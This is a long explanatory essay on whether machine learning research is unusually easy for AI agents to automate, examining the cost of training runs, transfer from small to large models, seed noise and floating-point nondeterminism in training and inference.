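# Digital experiments and full access to internals as advantages for automating machine learning research

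## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the research is experimental. Researchers change how a program learns, run it, and measure whether the result improves. Several groups have now built research agents, which are AI systems that propose such changes, edit the code, run the experiments and act on the results. Many people who follow this work believe that machine learning is unusually easy for agents to take over because its experiments are themselves programs. Anyone with the files can copy a program, rerun it, change a single line or print out whatever it contains, whereas researchers can do very little of this with a cell culture or a chemical reaction.

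How much of this advantage over laboratory science is real depends on what happens inside an experiment, so an example is useful.

### One small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an extra component improves a small language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model is a long formula with perhaps ten million adjustable numbers, called weights. The data are short stories that software has split into words and fragments of words.

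A training run is one full execution of the program that adjusts a model's weights, which start out random. The program takes a batch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next piece, and compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next to calculate the loss, the number that training minimizes. For language models, the loss is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. The loss on a piece is about 1.39 if *p* is 1/4, about 0.69 if *p* is 1/2, and zero if *p* is 1. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all of them a little, and takes the next batch. A run may consist of tens of thousands of these steps.

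The program picks the starting weights and the order of the stories at random. Computers imitate randomness with a formula that starts from a single number, the random seed, so the same seed produces the same starting weights and the same order. The program also occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Training can resume from a checkpoint if the program also saved its position in the data and the state of the optimizer, the routine that sets the size and direction of each step.

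A low loss on the training stories might only mean that the model has memorized them, so the researcher keeps some stories back as held-out data. Strictly, held-out data must not be used to train the model or to choose between versions of it, and the second condition is easy to break without noticing. The researcher may also run a downstream evaluation, which tests what the finished model can do, such as answering questions about a story that was not in its training data.

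The researcher trains the model once with the extra component and once without it (an ablation). The held-out loss is 1.52 with the component and 1.55 without it, so the component seems to help. But with another random seed, the same two programs might have given 1.56 and 1.54.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the case for easy automation has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Running code is enough to carry out every step of an experiment.
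2. A researcher can copy a run and repeat it exactly, at low cost.
3. A researcher can change one thing while everything else stays the same.
4. Everything inside the system is open to reading.
5. A machine can score the result.
6. Therefore an automated researcher meets fewer obstacles in machine learning than in a laboratory science.

Advocates seldom set out the argument this way. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, comes close when it attributes the computational and formal sciences' lead in automation to their material, which is "digital, executable, replayable, and comparatively inspectable". Compilers, tests and benchmark scores give quick feedback in these fields. The survey also lists what limits automation in any field: how freely researchers can manipulate what they study, how fast and cheap the feedback is, whether they can observe intermediate states and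 undo an intervention, and how much accountability attaches to the final claim. All of these except accountability have some counterpart among the five premises.

The contrast with the laboratory is clearest for premise 1. *Airalogy* (2025), which proposes a system for recording research data digitally, gives the example of an experiment on dispersing carbon nanotubes. A laboratory without access to a scanning electron microscope cannot do it, however good the AI's plan, whereas a computational experiment needs only code and a virtual environment to run in. The difference is one of degree, since "cloud" laboratories already let scientists configure and run physical experiments remotely through software. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) proposes a common programming layer through which AI systems could specify such experiments and laboratory instruments could execute them. If that works, something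 like premise 1 will be true of other sciences too. It would not make the other premises true of them, because even a robot that handles a cell culture perfectly cannot make an identical copy of it.

Premise 3 depends on premise 2. If two runs of an unchanged program give different results, then a difference between a changed and an unchanged program may not be caused by the change, and the researcher has to repeat the experiment and average the results, as a biologist would. Premise 4 depends less on the others. It concerns full observability, the ability to read and record every weight and internal value, though not necessarily to understand what they mean. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has contrasted this access with what neuroscientists can see of a brain.

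And the conclusion is only comparative. Fewer obstacles than in biology may still be a great many.

### Carrying out, choosing, and going fast

Discussions of automated research often conflate the claims that AI systems can carry out experiments, that they can choose which experiments to run, and that AI progress would then be fast. The premises are mainly relevant to the first claim.

Researchers themselves make the first division, between having research ideas and executing them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from industry (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), universities and nonprofits. Fifteen of them made this distinction, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. An earlier set of interviews, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers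 on automation of AI R&D*, also separated implementing experiments from creating hypotheses. Some participants' accounts of their working days suggested that agents able to pass tests of implementation and debugging might take over half of a researcher's hours. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws a similar line between two jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing power. The five premises describe the engineer's work rather well but cover little of the scientist's.

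If trials take few resources and a machine can score them, an agent with poor judgement about which experiments to run can make up for it by running many. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues described research automation as an enormous search through the settings of a model and its training, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that the field mostly advances by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and repairing it. He also argues that much research consists of variations on existing experiments, for which AI systems could pick the parameters to vary.

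This route works only as far as computing power allows, and only where a score shows how good an idea is. Doubters question the second condition. A PhD student in the same interviews argued that the value of research ideas has a long tail, with most of them mediocre and a few very important, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. Two participants thought that AI systems could easily generate many ideas, and that weeding out the bad ones was the hard part. If they are right, automating the choice of ideas depends on whether premise 5 holds.

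*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) treats automation and fast progress as separate claims and uses a toy model to show the difference. In the model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers bring enough progress for the same computers to run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though no human is involved. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months and progress speeds up. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times that AI software doubles in capacity for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought first puts *r* at roughly 1 to 4, then lowers the estimate to between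 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware, a range that includes both outcomes.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also considered other scenarios. In one, AI takes over coding and running experiments, and the tasks it cannot do limit the overall pace of research. In another, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Both scenarios are compatible with all five premises.

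### Who believes it

Eth and Davidson make a version of the argument that stresses premise 1. They say software progress could be especially rapid because physical manufacturing does not limit it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He reads the evidence as showing that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he thinks it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate.

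In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues report that people at the companies explained this difference by their own experience of rapid progress, while more sceptical participants said the companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Participants named computing power as a concrete limit in eleven interviews and data in five.

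These counts are limited evidence, because the researchers invited 182 people, the 25 who accepted were not a random sample, and one author alone devised the categories for the answers. The interviews also date from August and September 2025, when some participants spoke of AI systems that could manage software tasks that would take a skilled person one to two hours. By May 2026 Clark was citing about twelve hours. The participants' reasoning is less dated. Even the student who doubted whether AI could recognize important ideas accepted the comparison with the laboratory, saying that validation in biology or drug discovery can take months or years, so the feedback is far slower.

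Still, the record of research agents so far is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* observes that developers build and evaluate these agents predominantly within computer science. The five premises would explain that, but so would the developers' own interests. As Toner and colleagues point out, staff at AI companies know their models well enough to frame tasks that suit them, and AI research is their daily work. Their report also sets out a less hopeful reading of the successes, in which AI has taken over only the tasks that are unusually easy to delimit, describe and assess. In that case, rapid progress on those tasks would only bring the field to its next obstacle sooner.

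### Noise and ambiguity

The objections most directly relevant to the premises concern seed noise, hidden nondeterminism and ambiguous evaluation. The first two do not come up in the interviews, but people who build or audit research agents tend to worry about them.

Seed noise, the spread in results between runs that differ only in their random seed, made the comparison of 1.52 with 1.55 inconclusive. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems and uses seed noise as the unit for measuring improvements. The framework first measures how much the score varies between seeds. When the agent finds a best result on one seed, the framework repeats the run with fresh seeds, reports their mean instead, and credits an improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) reports on a coding agent for federated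 learning, in which many institutions or devices train a model together without pooling their data. It warns that the best result of a single search can depend on the seed, and recommends using the agent to produce and sort candidates, not for final claims.

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can still differ because of hidden nondeterminism. Hardware, libraries or scheduling can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Running a trained language model can also be nondeterministic, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites work on eliminating this. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as stated, although the differences may be small enough to ignore for many purposes.

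Ambiguous evaluation is harder to quantify. Part of the ambiguity arises because only a program that implements an idea can be scored, and another program for the same idea may do better or worse. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It held the descriptions of ideas fixed for 31 classification tasks on tabular data, had AI systems write independent programs for them, and compared the programs that had won selection with fresh implementations of the same idea. The winners scored 0.38 and 0.45 accuracy-equivalent points higher under two ways of producing the code. This evidence is weak. None of the four primary tests found a significant effect, and in an analysis that accounted for how faithfully the programs followed the descriptions, removing one task cut one of the advantages from 0.33 to 0.01. But whatever the size of the effect,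 a research agent that judges ideas by program scores has to account for the difference between an idea and its implementation.

The other part is the gap between a score and what the researcher wanted to know. *AutoResearch AI* expresses confidence in digital experiments but places the limit of automation here, because running the code can establish that a metric improved but not whether the resulting claim is important or holds more generally. A machine can report that the loss of the small story model fell by 0.03, but it takes further experiments and some judgement to find out whether the model now tells better stories or whether the same component would help a model a thousand times larger. The forum post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* takes a reasonably balanced view. It says evaluation may well be easier in machine learning than in most fields, because feedback is quicker and a method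 can be tried on many benchmarks. But good scores have misled people there too, and the post cites ChatGPT's sycophancy and the results of Meta's Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The post ultimately judges success by lasting adoption by other people, which nobody can measure at the end of a training run.

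## Experiments that consist of code, and what they cost

A chemist who wants to make a new inorganic compound has to obtain, weigh and mix powders, then heat them in a furnace, often for many hours. When the product has cooled, she grinds it and puts it into an X-ray diffractometer, which records the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays. She then has to work out from the resulting pattern of peaks which compounds the sample contains. According to premise 1, a machine learning researcher can do the equivalent of all this by running code.

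### A laboratory run by robots

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a good comparison because it automates the physical steps as well. Robots weigh and mix the powders, move them in and out of furnaces, and grind the products for the diffractometer. Software proposes the recipes, interprets the diffraction patterns, and proposes another recipe when one fails. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The lab tried roughly 350 recipes, or about 20 a day, which is very fast for this kind of chemistry.

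Other chemists disputed what the lab had made. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of the patterns unreliable. They also noted that the predicted compounds were perfectly ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

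So the robots handled the powders well enough, and the trouble came with the interpretation of the signal.

The small language model from the previous section needs no physical handling. Its training stories never run out, and software prepares them once for all later experiments. The training run replaces the furnace and still takes time, in this case computing time. A few lines of code then calculate the held-out loss. Most of the work of identifying the product is also gone. Nobody has to infer from indirect evidence what the trained model consists of, because the weights are in one file and the program that produced them is in another.

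Code can differ from what the people who wrote it believe it to be. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a case from a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A setting in the program was meant to control how far back in the text the model could look, but the compiled code silently ignored it. The human contributors overlooked this for months until an AI agent found it. Any experiment that varied this setting in the meantime would have compared two identical programs. Some machine learning research also needs the physical world. One of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave robotics as an example of a field severely limited by the supply of real-world data.

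### Autoresearch

The clearest demonstration of premise 1 so far is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program published in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a working setup for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight. Only three files matter. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and is off limits to the agent. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions in plain English, which the human researcher writes and revises.

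The agent works in a loop. It thinks of a change, edits the one file it may edit, and trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train most models. The scoring code then computes the model's loss on held-out text as a single number in bits per byte, a unit that also allows comparisons between models that split text differently. If the number has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

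Training every model for the same five minutes allows a fair comparison between a change to the model's size and a change to the optimizer. A larger model learns more from each training step, but each step takes longer, so a fixed number of steps would favour large models regardless of the time they took. However, a fixed time makes the result depend on the hardware. As Karpathy notes, the agent finds the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes, and somebody with a slower chip may get a different answer.

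VentureBeat reported that in one overnight session the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. Failures are common but cost little, and unlike failed experiments in a robot laboratory, they require no cleanup. One user who left the program running on a Mac Mini found that 26 of 35 experiments had failed or crashed.

The best-known result comes from a private version of the program, which Karpathy ran for two days on a 12-layer language model. (A layer is one of the stages through which a model passes its input, and models with more layers are generally larger.) The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which Karpathy then applied to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the public log of his project for training small models, records how long such a model takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in average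 score across 22 tests. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, on a machine with eight GPUs. Karpathy said he had thought the code was already well tuned.

Part of the saving came from using less text. The improved 24-layer model reached the required level with 8.7 pieces of text per weight, down from 9.5 for the earlier one. Karpathy trained the final version five times, and its average score was 0.2690, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565. That is decent evidence that the 20 changes help as a group, but not that each one does, because the agent had picked them using noisy scores. In a Hacker News comment, he reported that a further round had cut the time to 1.65 hours. For that round he had told the agent to look for ideas in another project on fast training, and it found new pieces of architecture as well as better settings.

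The A-Lab took 17 days to try half as many recipes as this agent tried in two days. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) puts the rent for a machine with eight GPUs at about $24 an hour. If the two-day search used one such machine the whole time, it cost about $1,150, not counting the fees for the agent.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that some critics complained Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. AutoML systems mostly varied a design at random or by imitating evolution. He is probably right about the difference, but the comparison still bears on premise 1. Machine learning experiments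 were just as executable ten years ago, which was enough to automate the tuning of settings, but automating more than that required agents that could read and write programs.

### The price of a run

The main objection to the "low cost" half of premise 2 is that a program can be expensive to run even though copying it costs almost nothing. Karpathy allowed for this in a post that Kahn quotes, where he claimed that agents can improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or that has a more efficient substitute, such as training a smaller network.

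The cost of training rises steeply with the size of the model. As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. A larger model also needs more text to make good use of its weights, and the current estimate in nanochat is that 10.5 pieces per weight is the most efficient amount. At that ratio, training takes about 63*N*² operations, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about a hundred times as many operations.

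Suppose a researcher has a thousand ideas and tests each one with a five-minute run on a single GPU. The runs would take about 83 GPU-hours in total and cost about $250 at $3 per GPU-hour. They would take about three and a half days on one GPU, or less than an hour on a hundred GPUs if the ideas do not build on one another.

For the same $250 the researcher could repeat the 1.80-hour run of the 24-layer model not quite six times, since each repeat takes 14.4 GPU-hours. But the 24-layer model is tiny by commercial standards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about 230,000 times as many as in an early run in Karpathy's log, which performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 3.04 hours on eight GPUs. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 5.6 million GPU-hours, or more than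 three weeks on ten thousand GPUs, and cost $17 million. Repeating it once would cost as much as 67 million of the five-minute experiments, and probably more, because keeping thousands of chips working together wastes some of their capacity.

Copying the code of the large run still takes a few seconds, but this is no longer a useful advantage over chemistry. Repeating the run would cost $17 million, and a chemistry laboratory would also rarely repeat a synthesis that expensive.

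Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and *nanochat* puts the cost of training a model of the same ability today at $48. A student can now afford an experiment that only a company could afford seven years ago. This helps anyone studying models of that size. Researchers who want to improve the largest current models don't benefit in the same way, because those models have grown in the meantime.

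### Where researchers' time goes

Whether the price of runs limits research depends on what else takes up researchers' time, which in 2024 was mostly programming. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, gives the full account of Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers, mentioned in the previous section. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this took relatively little time. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex method. Another had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, a technique that saves computation by letting a model relate each piece of text to only some of the others.

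These accounts also qualify premise 1. Someone has to write the code first, and failures are hard to interpret because a program may not correctly implement the idea behind it, as the previous section explained. In Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the short version of the report, one participant imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper, hearing that it had failed, and not knowing whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Another participant said that the worst errors produce no error message, only mathematically wrong results.

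The people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Two participants described it in detail, and one of them kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and painstakingly organised their submission to a shared computing cluster. Three of the eight thought that a lack of computing power might delay automation even once AI systems were capable enough, since a company might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models rather than for research agents.

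This was the situation in 2024, before research agents could take over much of the programming. As they take it over, runs make up a larger share of the remaining work. If a project takes six days of programming and four days of training runs, an infinitely fast programmer would shorten it from ten days to four, making it 2.5 times as fast. In general, if runs take up a fraction *f* of the time and cannot overlap with the rest, perfect automation of everything else speeds up the project by a factor of at most 1/*f*.

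In March 2024, a year before publication, Forethought put a more elaborate version of this thought experiment to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so that the company had 900 times as much mental labour. The company's computing power would keep growing at the usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for computers, so extra labour would not bring enormous gains.

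Their estimates of the overall effect ranged from about 2 to 20 times faster progress, far less than 900. One expected ten years of progress in four or five years, and another expected sixty years of progress in three. The more optimistic estimates relied on getting more out of each run. With so much labour available, the copies could catch subtle bugs before a run started, watch every run and stop the useless ones early, and think harder about which experiments to run. Opinions on these gains differed widely, with estimates of how much eliminating bugs alone would speed up the experimental work ranging from 5% to a factor of five.

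The sample was only five people from the interviewers' professional network, and Forethought thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect rapid progress. Yet even this group mostly saw computing power as the limit.

### Small runs in place of large ones

The usual reply to the cost objection is that ideas can be tested on small models first. Karpathy, as quoted by Kahn, proposes that the big AI companies have a swarm of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Researchers already work roughly this way. According to Forethought, they often run large experiments at a smaller scale first, which removes most of the bugs, and the number of small experiments depends mainly on how fast people can write the code. Agents would therefore increase the number of these cheap experiments.

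One of the widest disagreements among the five researchers was over how much it would help to run experiments at smaller scales wherever possible. One expected the experimental work to go 5% faster, and another expected it to go ten times faster. In effect, they disagreed about how often a finding from a small model also holds for a large one.

Karpathy found his 20 changes on a 12-layer model and they also worked on a 24-layer model, but the increase in scale was modest. A standard run of the 12-layer model takes about five minutes on eight GPUs and the 24-layer model took about two hours, so the larger run used about 24 times as much compute. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need more than 200,000 times as much compute as the 24-layer run.

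Not every result in the same project transferred, even over this small difference in size. The batch size, or the amount of text in one training step, had been about half a million tokens, a value that Karpathy had tuned on a 12-layer model. When he trained a model with 26 layers, a million tokens worked better, and the change helped reduce the training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Because the best value changes with model size, he then replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. nanochat now accepts a change only if it is likely to work at other depths.

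There is evidence of transfer across a much larger gap in scale, from very small models to frontier ones. The contest that METR examined asks participants to train a model with 124 million weights to a set loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the early records introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted for models of commercial size. The share of such discoveries that would transfer is unknown, because the list of records doesn't show which ideas failed in the contest or which ones companies tried on large models and dropped. METR warns that training 124 million weights probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion.

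A search on small models can accept changes that don't help large models, or reject changes that would. The first error is less serious, because a test at the next size up will expose it at moderate cost. The second is more serious because nobody tests the rejected change again. A researcher whom Forethought interviewed gave two possible examples of the second error. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, may be ineffective at a small scale but work with more computing power. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. An agent that reverts every change that shows no benefit after five minutes would have reverted both.

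Such ideas may also be the most valuable. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work METR cites, found that the largest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Their examples include the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. METR concludes that a discovery like Muon could transfer well if its benefit also grows with scale. But such a benefit is small in a small model, where an agent can easily mistake it for noise.

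Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several sizes and looking at the trend. Suppose they train models of relative size 1, 2 and 4, each with and without a change. If cost grows with the square of size, the six runs cost 2 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 42 units, whereas a single run at size 64 costs 4,096. If the change lowers the loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 as size increases, it deserves a larger test even though the first gain was small. If the gains shrink instead, the researchers can skip the larger test and save the money. The small runs are worth their cost as long as the trend continues, but they can't reveal a method that has no effect at these three sizes and begins to work only at larger ones.

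## Exact reruns and hidden nondeterminism

Cost aside, premise 2 claims that a researcher can repeat a run exactly. Suppose the researcher with the small story model trains it again with the same program, data and random seed. This is the easiest kind of repetition because the team and setup are the same. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) call it repeatability in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. "The same result" can still mean three things. In an exact rerun, all ten million weights match those of the first run to the last bit. In a looser sense, the weights differ but the held-out loss is again 1.52. In the loosest sense, the loss is 1.53 but the researcher still concludes that the extra component helps.

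An exact rerun guarantees the same number and the same conclusion, but a researcher can get either result without an exact rerun. Researchers in biology and chemistry can usually aim only to reproduce the conclusion. A computer produces the same output when it performs the same operations on the same inputs in the same order, but that order can change between runs, so exact reruns aren't automatic.

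### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers used in training in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, like scientific notation. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because the exact answer of 1,253.4 does not fit. The 64-bit format known as double precision keeps about 16 digits, but it can lose a number in the same way:

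(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In the second line, −10²⁰ + 1 rounds back to −10²⁰, so the 1 disappears before the two large numbers cancel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that adds up eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero. Language models mostly use formats with far fewer digits than double precision, so their rounding is coarser.

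A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums, and a GPU saves time by dividing them among its cores. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number. The software can let each core add its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, which programmers call an atomic addition. The order of the additions depends on when each core finishes, so it can change from run to run. Alternatively, the software can form five groups of twenty and add up each group and then the five subtotals, both in a fixed order.

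Adding numbers in a fixed order often takes little extra time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that one fixed-order method took 0.2% longer than the best method with atomic additions on an older NVIDIA GPU and 7.8% longer on a newer one. On an AMD chip, a fixed-order method was the fastest. But some operations become much slower. One that adds the rows of one table to listed positions in another took 161 microseconds in a fixed order and 13 without one.

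### How training amplifies a rounding difference

A difference in the last digit can grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A small difference in the weights changes the next correction, which changes the weights further. If the difference doubled every ten steps, one part in ten billion would become as large as the weights themselves in about 330 steps, and a run may have tens of thousands of steps.

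Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much GPU nondeterminism changes the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They trained it 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varied seeds. They concluded that the GPU's nondeterminism dominates the other sources of randomness, since it alone produces a standard deviation 74% as large as all the sources combined.

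That reading assumes the sources contribute separate shares, but a later experiment suggests they don't. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a smaller image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They also tried altering one starting weight by the smallest amount its 32-bit format allows, a change that ought to be negligible.

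| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU library left nondeterministic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

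If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add up and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47, but it was 0.26. Any one source is apparently enough to make training runs diverge, and the runs end up about equally far apart however small the first difference was. So Morin and Willetts' 74% doesn't show that the GPU matters more than the seeds. Varying only the seeds might well have produced nearly the whole spread too.

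In one pair of runs, the two models began identical except for one bit. After three passes over the data, one classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%, but by the end of training they had reached 90.12% and 90.0%. The repeat is good enough for measuring how accurate this kind of network is, but not for studying which images it gets wrong, because two such models typically disagree on about one image in ten.

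This instability did not appear in linear models, which have no intermediate layers. Changing one bit left all their test-set predictions unchanged, but adding a single layer was enough to produce the effect. Summers and Dinneen also found it in a small language model, whose perplexity (the exponential of the loss) averaged about 75 with a standard deviation of 0.19 after one-bit changes. Perplexity therefore typically varied by only a fraction of a percent, although the models themselves differed.

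Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network to classify 2,708 scientific publications from their contents and the citations between them. They fixed everything except the order of addition in a single operation. After ten passes over the data, 1,000 identically configured training runs had produced 1,000 different sets of weights, but all of them reached similar losses, and the models' outputs differed on average by about four parts in a million. The differences were probably this small because the training was short and the network shallow.

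### Other causes

Even if the researcher removes every atomic addition and gets the same weights each time, a colleague who runs the program on another machine may get different ones. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish determinism, which means getting the same bits on the same machine in the same software environment, from reproducibility across different hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) similarly separates software causes, which a consistent order of operations can remove, from differences in chip design.

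Some of these differences are easy to overlook. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, one chip may round only at the end, while another may also round after the multiplication. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues note that the same random seed produces different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own random number generator.

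With a conventional data loader, moving a training run from eight GPUs to sixteen also changes the order in which the model sees the training examples, because the loader divides them according to the number of GPUs.

Software can also cause nondeterminism. Many programs time several versions of an operation when they start and keep the fastest. These versions compute the same mathematics but not necessarily the same bits, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They add that a new driver can change the bits an unmodified program produces. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write their models, has a deterministic mode, but guarantees its results only for one release on one platform. The documentation isn't always reliable either. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues requested a deterministic version of one operation,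 PyTorch stopped with an error.

The code, data and seed therefore don't fully describe an experiment. A complete description also includes the chip, the driver, the library versions, the number of devices and how the data are loaded. Recording all this is tedious for people but easy for a research agent.

A physical experiment can't match the exact reruns of a digital one. Lynnerup and colleagues trained a real robot arm ten times with the same seed to reach for target points. The first seven runs went similarly, but the last three diverged. The team suspected a physical problem, such as delayed sensor readings, but never established the cause. In the manufacturer's simulator, which used the same control software, all ten learning curves stayed close together.

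### Running a finished model

Rounding also affects finished models. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses a language model's next piece of text. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable piece, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 pieces of text. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

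An ordinary language model uses almost no atomic additions when it generates text, so the unpredictable order in which cores finish rarely affects its output, although many people had blamed that order for the nondeterminism. The company found that a GPU produces identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reached the same result in its own measurements of two widely used inference programs.

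Identical requests can produce different outputs because the server's load from other users varies. A server processes several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can calculate complete sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits single sums among several cores, which changes the order of addition. When two continuations are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same dependence on the batch in text-to-image models.

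Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, which fell to 42 after the company improved one component. SGLang's developers added the method to their inference program in the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. *Detent* (2026) claims the same independence from the batch at close to normal speed.

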